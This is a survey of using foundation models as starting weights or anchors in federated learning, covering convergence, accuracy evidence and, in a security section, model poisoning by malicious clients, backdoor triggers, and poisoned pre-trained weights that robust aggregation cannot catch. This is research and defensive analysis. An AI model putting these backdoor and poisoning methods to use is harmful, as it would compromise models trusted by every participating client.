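# Foundation models as a starting point and anchor in federated learning: convergence, malicious clients and poisoned weights

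## Federated training, foundation models and the ways to combine them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A central server combines these weights into a new shared model and sends it out again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with phones in mind, since people's photos and typed messages make good training data but collecting them in a data centre raises privacy concerns. Hospitals are the other standard example. *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (Hatfaludi and Serban, 2025) points to diagnostic models that need patient data from several hospitals.

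Federated learning experiments long started from random weights, but an operator today can usually obtain a foundation model, which has already been trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Using one tends to make federated training faster, and it may also limit the damage a dishonest participant can do. Less obviously, clients may end up holding a valuable model that its owner would rather keep private, and anything harmful hidden in that model can reach every client before training begins. Which of these risks an operator faces depends on how the foundation model is incorporated into training.

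### One round at three clinics

Take three clinics that want a common model for reading skin photographs but will not pool their records. Clinic A has 100 records, clinic B has 300 and clinic C has 600. Training goes in rounds. The server sends out the current shared model, $w_t$. Each clinic starts from $w_t$ and makes a few passes over its own records, nudging the weights at each step in the direction that reduces its error. Clinic $k$ ends up with its own version, $w^k_{t+1}$, and returns it. The server then takes the average, giving each clinic a say in proportion to its records:

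$$w'_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of records at clinic $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clinics taking part. This is federated averaging (FedAvg). In plain FedAvg the average becomes the next shared model, so $w_{t+1} = w'_{t+1}$. The prime distinguishes the average from the next shared model, because some methods alter the average before sending it out.

For example, one of the model's millions of weights might be 0.50 when the round begins. Clinic A returns 0.20, clinic B 0.60 and clinic C 0.70. The server weights these values by each clinic's share of the records, so the new value is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.62. An unweighted average would have left it at 0.50. The clinics could instead send the changes, −0.30, +0.10 and +0.20, and the server would get the same result by adding their weighted average to 0.50. Most of the security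 literature works with these changes, which are called updates.

Averaging the weights of neural networks does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues showed that averaging two networks trained from different random starting weights gives a bad model, but averaging two trained from the same starting weights can give a model better than either. Every client therefore begins every round from the same $w_t$.

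### Clients whose data differ

Clinics see different kinds of patients. Clinic A might treat mostly children, while clinic C takes cancer referrals. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's records look like random draws from one common pool, and non-IID otherwise. Suppose $F_k(w)$ is the average error of weights $w$ on client $k$'s data, and $f(w)$ is the average error over all clients' data. $F_k$ would equal $f$ in expectation if records were assigned to clients at random, but it can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$ when the data are non-IID.

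Experimenters usually create this condition by dividing a public dataset unevenly among the clients. They may give each client only two classes of image, or draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. One number, the concentration parameter, controls how uneven the mixes are. When it is near zero, each client's data comes almost entirely from a few classes; at high values, all the clients have similar mixes. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a severe setting of 0.1 to divide CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images in ten classes. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), a tutorial on attacks and defences, uses a milder 0.35.

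Non-IID data cause client drift. During local training, each client moves toward the minimum of its own $F_k$ rather than that of $f$, and it drifts further the longer it trains between rounds. *Federated learning for remote IoT over LPWAN* (2026), which concerns sensors that monitor structures, describes a case close to the worst. Each client holds a single class, so the updates point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. Averaging after every step would solve this, but it would require constant communication, which is usually the scarce resource.

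Several methods are designed to reduce drift directly. *SCAFFOLD* (2019) has each client keep a correction term $c_i$, which in effect records the direction its own data tend to push the model, while the server keeps the average of these terms, $c$. The client then trains on its gradient plus $c - c_i$, which replaces its own bias with the average across clients. FedProx instead penalizes each client for moving far from $w_t$ within a round. Both methods use only information the clients collectively have, whereas a foundation model adds information from outside.

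### Four ways to use a foundation model, or not

We write $w_{pre}$ for the foundation model's weights. The models used as foundation models in federated experiments are often small by current standards. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, start from image networks trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, and from a compressed version of the language model GPT-2. Sometimes only part of the model can be reused. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes needs a new final layer before it can sort skin lesions into ten, and that layer normally starts with random weights.

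The baseline is a **random start**, which does not use $w_{pre}$. The server draws $w_0$ at random, and the clients train the model only on their own data.

**Weight initialisation** is the simplest way to use a foundation model in federated training. The server sets $w_0 = w_{pre}$, sends it to the clients and then runs FedAvg as usual. The algorithm doesn't use $w_{pre}$ after the first round, so nothing limits how far the clients' data can move the shared model from it.

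The foundation model can also serve as an **anchor**, a fixed point that pulls on the shared model throughout training. A client can do the pulling, by minimising $F_k(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{pre}\rVert^2$ instead of $F_k(w)$ alone, where $\lambda$ sets how hard it pulls. This looks like FedProx, but the FedProx penalty refers to $w_t$, which moves every round, while $w_{pre}$ stays where it is. Or the server can do it, after averaging:

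$$w_{t+1} = \frac{w'_{t+1} + a_t\, w_{pre}}{1 + a_t}$$

The anchor strength $a_t$ is the weight given to the foundation model relative to the clients' average. If $a_t = 1$ and a parameter is 0.40 in the foundation model and averages 0.62 across the clinics, the clinics get back 0.51. With $a_t = 0$, the formula reduces to FedAvg. *FedBaF* (Park, Pranav and colleagues, 2024) uses the server's version with a random start, so that the foundation model itself never leaves the server.

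Finally, the clients can train **a small add-on to the foundation model's frozen weights**. The add-on may be just the last layer. In the tutorial by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the clients train 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters, about 1.3 per cent. For language models, the add-on is more often LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Each client keeps a large matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, each client trains and sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

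LoRA fits awkwardly with averaging. In FedIT, the early federated version that *LoRA-FAIR* (2024) takes as its starting point, the server averages the $A$s and the $B$s separately, and the product of these averages is not the average of the clients' products. For example, if the matrices are single numbers and one client has $B = A = 1$ while another has $B = A = 3$, their corrections are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5, but the server gets 2 × 2 = 4. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) reviews several remedies, including freezing one of the two factors, which makes the averages agree but somewhat limits what the add-on can learn.

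| Arrangement | The server holds | Each client holds, besides its data | Each client sends back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | $w_t$ | $w_t$ | the full model |
| Weight initialisation | $w_{pre}$, then $w_t$ | $w_{pre}$ in the first round, then $w_t$ | the full model |
| Anchor, client pulls | $w_{pre}$ and $w_t$ | $w_{pre}$ throughout, and $w_t$ | the full model |
| Anchor, server pulls | $w_{pre}$ and $w_t$ | $w_t$, with $w_{pre}$ mixed in | the full model |
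| Frozen weights with add-on | $w_{pre}$ and the shared add-on | $w_{pre}$ throughout, and the add-on | the add-on |

When the foundation model is frozen, the clients and server exchange little data each round. Each client still needs the whole model on its own machine, because it has to run its data through the model to train the add-on.

### Who might attack

Federated learning has many possible attackers, including the server and anyone who can eavesdrop on the connection. Three matter most here because what they can do depends on which of these arrangements is used.

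A **malicious client** takes part in training and sends updates meant to do harm. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), such a client controls its own training data, its local training procedure and the weights it submits, and it can change tactics from round to round. It does not control the server's rule for combining updates or anything the honest clients do. A client that tampers only with its data and then trains as instructed is carrying out data poisoning. Tampering with the update itself is model poisoning, which is more powerful because the protocol does not check that an update came from honest training.

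Suppose clinic A is malicious and wants the weight from the earlier example to be 0.90. It has a tenth of the records, so it multiplies the change it wants by ten and reports 4.50 instead of 0.90. The average is then 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.42 = 1.05. The extra 0.15 comes from the honest clinics' updates. Late in training, when honest updates are close to zero, the average is almost exactly the value the attacker wants. The attacker can do this for every weight at once.

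Some attackers only want to ruin the model, which the operator will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot. *FedGraph* (2026) defines it as hidden behaviour in which the model works normally on clean inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. In the clinics' model, the trigger might be a small blue sticker beside the lesion, and the chosen output might be "benign". Bagdasaryan and colleagues also consider triggers that are natural features rather than something the attacker adds, such as a racing stripe that makes the model label a car as a bird.

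The usual measure of a backdoor attack is the attack success rate, which *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines as the fraction of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. An unattacked model also assigns some of these inputs to that class by mistake, so the rate means little without the unattacked model's rate for comparison.

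A **curious client** wants the foundation model or information it contains. It can follow the protocol and send honest updates every round, because it only needs a copy of what the server sends, which it can study for as long as it likes. According to Park and colleagues, it could take $w_{pre}$ for its own business, try to work out whether a particular record was in the foundation model's training data (membership inference), or try to reconstruct such data from the weights (model inversion). A client that receives $w_{pre}$ can simply save it, but an outsider who can only query a model has to imitate it from its answers, an attack that P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, call model extraction.

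A **supplier of poisoned weights** controls only $w_{pre}$. It acts before the first round and need not take part in training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes the direct form of this attack outside federated learning, where someone publishes a capable model with a backdoor and a developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, study an indirect form, where the server trains the starting weights on synthetic data that it requests from a foundation model. The attacker tampers with the instructions to the foundation model, which poisons the synthetic data and, through them, the weights that every client receives.

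### Robust aggregation, and what it cannot reach

The standard answer to malicious clients is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that a few bad updates cannot move very far. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse one such rule, the coordinate-wise median. "Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may send anything. For each weight, the server sorts the clients' values and takes the middle one. If clinic A reports 4.50 and the other two clinics report 0.60 and 0.70, the median is 0.70, and it would still be 0.70 if clinic A reported a million.

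Norm clipping limits the size of an update instead. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, have the server measure the length of each client's update $\Delta$, taken over all the weights together, and scale down any that exceed a bound $M$:

$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert / M)}$$

If the single weight is the whole model and $M = 0.30$, Clinic A's change of +4.00 shrinks to +0.30, the honest clinics' changes stay the same, and the weighted average gives a new value of 0.68.

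Both rules have drawbacks. The median counts each clinic once, regardless of size, and would have discarded clinic A's honest 0.20 as well as its dishonest 4.50, though the honest figure was real information about different patients. The median also needs most clients to be honest. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* and add that non-IID data make attacks harder to detect, because honest updates already differ so much that a crafted one can pass for normal. The median also conflicts with a common privacy measure. Many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server has no individual values from which to take a median.

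Against a supplier of poisoned weights these rules fail for a more basic reason. After $T$ rounds of weight initialisation followed by robust aggregation, the shared model is

$$w_T = w_{pre} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Agg}_t$$

where $\mathrm{Agg}_t$ is the combined update in round $t$. The rule governs the terms in the sum, and the backdoor sits in $w_{pre}$, outside it. Nor is there anything odd in the updates for the rule to catch: as Li, Wu and Wang point out, the clients are honest and train on clean data, so their updates show next to no anomalies.

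If a weight affects the output only when the blue sticker is in the picture, and no clinic has such pictures, all three clinics return that weight unchanged. Their updates to it are zero, so the mean, median and clipped mean of those updates are also zero. In real networks, the same weights process both clean and triggered inputs, so ordinary training may weaken a backdoor by accident, though how much it does so has to be tested by experiment. The aggregation rule doesn't help remove the backdoor, and clipping could even hinder its removal, because it keeps the model within a distance $T \times M$ of the poisoned start. Using $w_{pre}$ as an anchor is worse, because the server then mixes the poisoned weights back in every round.

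## What starting from pre-trained weights does to speed and accuracy

Operators accept these risks because federated training generally goes better from pre-trained weights than from random ones. *FedSQ* (2026) describes starting from ImageNet weights as common practice. But "better" can mean three different things, which papers often don't distinguish.

Starting from pre-trained weights is claimed to have three benefits. Training needs fewer rounds to reach a given accuracy, final accuracy (the level at which further rounds stop helping) is higher, and accuracy falls less when clients' data differ (non-IID data). Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose the three clinics reach 85 per cent accuracy after 50 rounds from pre-trained weights and after 200 from random ones, and both runs then stop improving. The foundation model has only reduced communication. If it instead adds five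 points whether patients are spread evenly or unevenly across the clinics, it has raised final accuracy without making training less sensitive to uneven data.

### Fifteen algorithms, two starting points

Until 2022 researchers mostly tested federated algorithms from random weights. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the results would hold from a pre-trained start. They built 15 algorithms by pairing five client methods with three server methods. The clients could use:

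- ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small step after each batch of records
- full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the client's records at once
- FedProx, FedNova or MimeLite, all of which aim to cope with differences among clients

The server treated the average update as a gradient. It could take a plain step, add momentum, or use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. When the clients use SGD, the method is called FedAvg if the server takes a plain step and FedAdam if it uses Adam.

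Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and three datasets already divided by user: FEMNIST (handwritten characters, grouped by writer), Stack Overflow posts and Reddit comments. The image networks started from ImageNet weights, and the language models were trained to predict the next word. The researchers tuned the learning rates separately for each starting point, trained for roughly 1,000 rounds, and averaged the results of three runs.

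Every algorithm tested was more accurate after the same number of rounds when it started from pre-trained weights, with gains of up to 40 per cent. The differences in accuracy between algorithms also became much smaller, and their ranking changed. FedAdam did consistently well, especially on the two text datasets, while the methods designed for differences among clients lost most of their advantage. This held even when some clients did more work than others. In one test, 30 per cent of the clients made between one and five passes over their data each round and the rest made one. FedNova, which corrects for unequal work, beat plain SGD when training started from random weights, but FedAdam with plain SGD beat all the specialised methods when it started from pre-trained weights.

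A researcher who tests a new algorithm only from random weights may report an advantage that most operators won't get. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing from both random and pre-trained weights.

The local training results are the most relevant to speed. More local passes per round lowered the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training started from random weights, as expected from client drift, but not when it started from pre-trained weights. Clients starting from pre-trained weights could therefore do more work between rounds. The kind of local update also mattered less with pre-trained weights. Taking many small local steps normally requires much less communication than sending back a full-batch gradient, but here the two methods gave almost the same accuracy.

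Training only the last layer, with the rest of the network frozen, came close to full training on Stack Overflow but did much worse on CIFAR-10.

The 40 per cent figure compares the two starts after a fixed number of rounds, so if the random run was still improving, part of the difference may reflect slower learning rather than lower final accuracy. The experiments establish that pre-trained weights give a more accurate model for the same amount of communication, which may be all an operator wants to know. They are weaker evidence about the accuracy each run would eventually have reached.

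### The gap to pooled data

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2022) instead measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping the clients' data apart. In *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning*, they trained each model twice, once with FedAvg and once on all the clients' data in one place, and compared the results.

They divided CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, among ten clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. The other datasets have more natural divisions: iNaturalist's photographs of species are split by location, and Cityscapes' street scenes are split by city, with one client for each of 18 German cities. On Cityscapes, the model has to label every pixel. Most runs started from ImageNet weights. Because Tiny-ImageNet is drawn from ImageNet, its runs started from weights trained on the scene dataset Places365, to avoid testing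 on images the model had already seen.

| Task | Random start: federated / pooled | Gap | Pre-trained start: federated / pooled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7 / 91.7 | 9.0 | 90.8 / 93.3 | 2.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.4 / 47.5 | 5.1 | 50.3 / 52.9 | 2.6 |
| iNaturalist, 39 clients | 20.9 / 48.5 | 27.6 | 46.6 / 58.4 | 11.8 |
| iNaturalist, 136 clients | 12.2 / 48.5 | 36.3 | 45.6 / 58.4 | 12.8 |
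| Cityscapes | 41.0 / 57.2 | 16.2 | 67.6 / 71.1 | 3.5 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 75.4 / 80.5 | 5.1 | 83.4 / 85.0 | 1.6 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 46.4 / 59.1 | 12.7 | 52.6 / 59.6 | 7.0 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for Cityscapes, where they measure the overlap between predicted and true regions. Pre-training helped both pooled and federated training, but it helped federated training more. On iNaturalist, pooled training gained 9.9 points, against 25.7 and 33.4 for the federated runs, even though it had plenty of room to improve. On CIFAR-10, pooled training was already above 90 per cent, so its smaller gain might be due to a ceiling. On Tiny-ImageNet, Cityscapes and the tweets, the federated model with a pre-trained start beat the pooled model without one.

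This is better evidence that pre-training raises final accuracy. The runs lasted 100 rounds with a learning rate that fell tenfold every 30, so they had largely settled by the end. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues ran the random start for 50 more rounds and saw no improvement. That counts against the idea that random runs simply needed more time, although the extra rounds had little chance to help if the learning rate was already tiny. The comparison also slightly favored the random start, because Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate that suited it and used that rate for both.

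Like Nguyen and colleagues, they found that specialised algorithms made little difference once training started from real pre-trained weights. FedProx and two other methods then performed about as well as plain FedAvg.

An operator without a suitable foundation model can pre-train on computer-generated images instead. Chen and colleagues used fractals, abstract shapes drawn by repeatedly applying a few simple transformations. Their method produces two images from the same transformations and trains the network to recognise them as a pair. Although this pre-training uses no photographs, it raised federated accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.7 to 84.9 and the Cityscapes score from 41.0 to 64.9, close to the 67.6 reached with ImageNet pre-training. Clients can also pre-train on their own unlabelled data. With CIFAR-10 divided more unevenly among clients, this raised accuracy from 74.4 to 79.8, but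 it added only 0.1 when the model already had ImageNet weights.

### Sensitivity to uneven data

Both 2022 studies found that pre-training helps more when clients' data differ more. Nguyen and colleagues trained FedAdam on IID and non-IID versions of all four datasets, and the gap between IID and non-IID results was much smaller when training started from pre-trained weights.

Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give a rough measure of how much pre-training reduces sensitivity to uneven data. When the Dirichlet parameter went from 0.3 to a more uneven 0.1, accuracy fell by 8.3 points with random starting weights (from 82.7 to 74.4) and by 2.9 points with ImageNet weights (from 90.8 to 87.9). The contrast is smaller when measured by the increase in errors, which was 48 per cent with random weights and 32 per cent with pre-trained ones, because the pre-trained model had fewer errors to begin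 with.

*Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) pre-trained a network on other image datasets and then ran FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. Pre-training improved accuracy by around 8 per cent with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, but by 2 per cent with a parameter of 0.5, which makes the clients' data more alike.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, at least one study, by Zhao and colleagues in 2018, found that starting from pre-trained weights did not reduce the problems caused by heterogeneity. Later evidence covers more datasets and fairly consistently suggests that it does, though much of that evidence comes from image benchmarks, particularly CIFAR-10.

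### Measurements inside training

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for differences in the training process itself. To see whether clients agree about which way to move, they used gradient diversity. If $\Delta_i$ is the update from client $i$ and $S$ is the set of clients in the round, then

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2}{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i \right\rVert^2}$$

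The numerator adds up the sizes of the individual updates, while the denominator measures the size of their sum. Three identical updates give 1/3, the lowest possible value for three clients. Three updates at right angles to one another give 1, and updates that partly cancel can give more. The clinics' changes of −0.30, +0.10 and +0.20 cancel completely, so the denominator is zero and the diversity is infinite.

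On a non-IID split of CIFAR-10, client updates from random weights were almost at right angles to one another. Updates from pre-trained weights were much less diverse, so less of each client's update was lost in averaging. Early in training, the combined updates also pointed in a more consistent direction from round to round, and the pre-trained weights were closer to where training ended.

The loss was also flatter at the pre-trained starting point. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its largest eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss bends in its most curved direction. On CIFAR-10 this was 662 from pre-trained weights and 4,843 from random ones. If the loss were quadratic, gradient descent would be unstable with any step larger than 2 divided by that eigenvalue, or about 0.003 from the pre-trained weights and 0.0004 from the random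 ones. Real losses are not quadratic, but a flatter start generally makes training easier. Pre-trained weights also had the lower eigenvalue on the other datasets: 26 against 356 on FEMNIST, 647 against 1,310 on Reddit, and 151 against 185 on Stack Overflow. The difference on Stack Overflow is so small that curvature alone can hardly explain the gain there.

Pre-training often does not lower a model's initial loss. On CIFAR-10, the network SqueezeNet started with a loss of 2.71 from pre-trained weights and 1.90 from random ones. On FEMNIST, the larger ResNet-18 started at 6.58 from pre-trained weights and 4.17 from random ones. The new, untrained final layer may be part of the reason. The pre-trained models still learned faster, so pre-training can help without lowering the initial loss.

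The two 2022 studies seem to disagree about client drift. Chen and colleagues measured the average change in accuracy when clients trained locally in each round, and the further change when the server averaged their models. Local training often lowered accuracy on the shared test data, because each client's model got worse on data it had not seen recently. This happened with both pre-trained and random starting weights, and they concluded that pre-training does not seem to reduce drift. Pre-training did make averaging more effective, particularly in early rounds. They also searched for the best possible combination of the clients' models, and FedAvg's simple average came much closer to it with pre-training.

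These findings are probably compatible. Nguyen and colleagues measured the directions of updates, typically after one local pass, while Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of local models after five passes. Clients can move in more similar directions and still end up with models that are worse for the other clients. Whether pre-training reduces drift therefore depends on whether drift is measured by update direction or by local model accuracy.

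### Labels the foundation model has never seen

CIFAR-10 is an easy test for ImageNet weights because both datasets consist of everyday photographs, including many of animals and vehicles. In *Rethinking the Starting Point*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Chu, Han and colleagues (2024) used separate classes for pre-training and federated learning. They pre-trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then drew federated tasks from the other 20, with five classes and ten clients in each.

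Ordinary pre-training on pooled data still raised the average accuracy from 75.32 to 81.30, but it also made accuracy less equal across clients. The variance rose from 41.39 to 69.44, an increase in standard deviation from about 6.4 points to 8.3.

The wider spread need not leave the worst-served clients worse off. Accuracy one standard deviation below the mean is about 73 per cent with pre-training and 69 per cent without. The mean rose by more than the spread grew, so most of the clients at the bottom probably gained too, though less than the others. Whether the wider spread is a drawback depends on whether the operator cares about equality between clients or about the accuracy of the worst-served client.

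Chu and colleagues' remedy, CoPreFL, makes pre-training resemble the federated task. It simulates clients with different data and divides each client's records into a support set and a query set. The clients train on their support sets and the server averages the results, as in an ordinary round. The clients then test the averaged model on their query sets, which play the part of data it will meet later. The server adjusts the model to reduce

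$$\gamma L_Q + (1-\gamma)\,\sigma_Q^2$$

where $L_Q$ is the total loss on the query sets, $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance of that loss across clients, and $\gamma$ sets how much the average counts against equality. Repeated over many rounds, this looks for weights that do well after federated training rather than before it.

CoPreFL reached 83.29 per cent accuracy with a variance of 34.69, so it beat ordinary pre-training on accuracy and the random start on equality. When both methods pre-trained on ImageNet, CoPreFL still had the lower variance, at 30.79 against 67.34, and its accuracy was 87.96 per cent against 86.75. The wider spread under ordinary pre-training therefore seems to come from the pre-training method, and more data did not fix it. However, an operator who wants to use CoPreFL has to run the pre-training and can't just download a model.

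In a harder test, which changed the style of image instead of the labels, Chu and colleagues pre-trained on art, cartoons and photographs, then ran federated training on sketches. CoPreFL reached 66.83 per cent accuracy and pre-training with FedAvg reached 62.23 per cent. The comparison did not include a model trained from random weights, so it ranks the pre-training methods but does not show how much any of them helped.

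### Photographs as preparation for X-rays

Medical images look little like the photographs in ImageNet. On a set of chest X-rays, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was 69.1 per cent starting from ImageNet weights, 68.9 per cent from random weights and 74.8 per cent from weights pre-trained on fractals. So a foundation model can be nearly useless as a starting point if it was pre-trained on the wrong kind of image, and pre-training on abstract shapes can work better than pre-training on millions of real photographs.

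That one dataset is not enough to generalise from. Siomos, Passerat-Palmbach and Tarroni (2024), in *An Architecture Built for Federated Learning*, combined three large chest X-ray collections into a task with four clients and eight labels. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 50 per cent is guessing. ImageNet weights improved all five networks they tested, by 3.4 to 9.7 points. The two studies used different X-rays and different scores, and it is unclear which difference matters.

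Pre-training on images similar to those in the federated task often helps further. In *Federated Medical Image Classification under Class and Domain Imbalance* (2026), the full method starts from ImageNet weights and trains on public medical data before federated training begins. Without the medical stage, FedAvg's average accuracy was about 3 per cent lower. Both versions start from pre-trained weights, so the result doesn't show how either compares with starting from random weights.

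The match between the pre-training data and the task may matter most when the system also protects privacy by adding noise. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) studies differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. It concerns medical imaging in general rather than federated learning, but many federated systems use the same protection. Each of five chest X-ray datasets served in turn as the test set for models trained on the other four. Under strong privacy, the average AUROC was 76.5 after pre-training on other X-rays, 67.3 from DINOv3 (a general vision model), 62.9 from ImageNet and 51.0 from random weights. Without privacy, the pre-trained starts all scored between 78.5 and 80.3, so a poor match did little harm. Noise presumably makes a poor match harder to correct during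 training, so the result depends more on the starting weights.

Gains also vary between tasks for reasons not obviously related to the domain. *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025) tests clients with mislabelled data. A pre-trained start raised accuracy from 60.37 to 75.35 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only from 89.32 to 90.67 per cent on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. Accuracy on PathMNIST still had room to improve, since adding the paper's method for handling wrong labels brought the pre-trained model to 96.13 per cent. However, the two datasets had different amounts of label noise, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the images.

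### The choice of network

Nguyen and colleagues showed that pre-training can change how algorithms rank, and it can also change how networks rank. Siomos and colleagues compared five 50-layer versions of ResNet, a widely used image network. The versions differ mainly in normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals on a steady scale. Batch normalisation uses averages over the current batch of images, which is awkward when every client has different images. Group normalisation works within a single image. The last two networks in the table normalise the weights instead, and ANFR, which Siomos and colleagues designed, adds a mechanism that learns which features to emphasise.

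| Network, trained with FedAvg | CIFAR-10: random / ImageNet | Chest X-rays: random / ImageNet | Skin lesions: random / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 80.89 / 91.71 | 78.44 / 82.80 | 54.02 / 66.01 |
| Group normalisation | 78.52 / 96.60 | 73.68 / 83.40 | 54.92 / 65.09 |
| Batch normalisation with feature weighting | 81.19 / 94.07 | 78.79 / 82.14 | 53.20 / 65.29 |
| Weight normalisation | 81.66 / 96.72 | 79.06 / 83.40 | 56.75 / 72.49 |
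| ANFR | 83.20 / 97.42 | 79.41 / 83.49 | 57.71 / 74.78 |

Group normalisation is the clearest example of how starting weights can change a ranking. On CIFAR-10, it came last from random weights, though close behind the others, and third from ImageNet weights, almost five points ahead of batch normalisation. Someone choosing a network by its results from random weights would have rejected it.

The choice of network still mattered after pre-training, unlike the choice of algorithm. The five networks' scores moved closer together on chest X-rays, but on skin lesions the gap between best and worst grew from 4.5 points to 9.7. Some of the change on CIFAR-10 and skin lesions may come from the training settings, which Siomos and colleagues altered for the randomly initialized runs. The size of each gain on those two datasets is therefore approximate, though the settings alone are unlikely to explain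 a difference of ten points or more.

### Starts that hurt

Pre-training rarely does clear harm in these studies, and most of the harm is small. The clearest case comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments with synthetic pre-training. An older method, which trains the network to name the fractal shapes in each image, gave lower federated accuracy than random weights on all three datasets: 73.0 against 74.4 on CIFAR-10, 51.0 against 51.4 on CIFAR-100, and 40.9 against 42.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Their own method used similar images and beat random weights on all three, so the pre-training task evidently mattered as much as the images.

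Too much pre-training on data from outside the federation can also remove the benefit. Chen, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Initialization Is Critical*, forecast electricity use from smart meters in London. They pre-trained models on five households, then ran federated training on fifteen others. Five passes over the first group's data lowered the average absolute error of one network, an LSTM, from 0.1599 without pre-training to 0.1566. Twenty passes raised it to 0.1620, slightly worse than no pre-training, although the squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was still a little better than from random weights. When the five households also took part in the federated training, twenty passes gave the best result of all, 0.1496. The model had probably begun to memorise the habits of particular households, which helps only if they are among the clients.

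These forecasts all come from a single random seed, and a difference of 0.0021 could easily be chance. The experiments support the claim about speed more firmly, since both networks tested improved faster in the early rounds after pre-training. They also add evidence about drift. With a pre-trained start, the clients' weights ended up closer together in most rounds but further apart in the first few, when the untrained model was still learning patterns common to every household.

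In their main CIFAR-10 runs, Siomos and colleagues kept a model only when it improved on held-out data. When they reported the last round instead, and changed some training settings to suit, the ImageNet-started network with batch normalisation scored 67.39 per cent, well below the 80.89 per cent that the same network reached from random weights. The two runs differ in too many ways to attribute the lower score to the foundation model, and group normalisation still reached 96.73 per cent. The result shows that a pre-trained start cannot make up for a network being badly suited to non-IID data.

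Fewer rounds do not always mean less total time. In *Scaling Synthetic-Image Pre-Training for Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Vision Models* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the server generates images that resemble the clients' data and pre-trains on them. More images made the federated stage converge faster, but the server took longer to generate and train on them. In a test on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, the total time to reach 70 per cent accuracy fell at first and then rose as the number of images grew. An operator who downloads ImageNet weights avoids this trade-off because someone else has already done the pre-training. If the operator needs a closer match to the clients' data, the time spent before the first round has to be weighed against the rounds saved.

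## Why a pre-trained start makes federated training easier

Pre-trained weights could help because they are already near a good solution, because they contain features that are hard for clients to learn from uneven data, or because they need to change very little during training. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about how long the advantage should last and which models should benefit most.

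### A shorter distance to travel

The simplest explanation is that a pre-trained model starts closer to $w^*$, the best weights for the federated task, so training has less error to remove. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Theoretically Quantify the Impacts of Local Updates*, worked this out exactly for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. They assume $m$ clients, each of which draws $n$ fresh random records every round, and a model with $p$ weights. Each client has its own best weights, and $\gamma^2$ is their average squared distance from $w^*$. The labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If every client takes one gradient step per round with learning rate $\eta$, the expected squared error after $t$ rounds is

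$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 = H^t\,\lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2 + \frac{1-H^t}{1-H}\,G$$

$$H = (1-\eta)^2 + \frac{\eta^2(p+1)}{mn}, \qquad G = \frac{\eta^2}{mn}\left[p\,\sigma^2 + (p+1)\,\gamma^2\right]$$

With a small enough learning rate, $H$ is below 1, so the term containing the starting distance shrinks every round. The other term contains the noise and the differences between clients, and does not depend on the starting distance.

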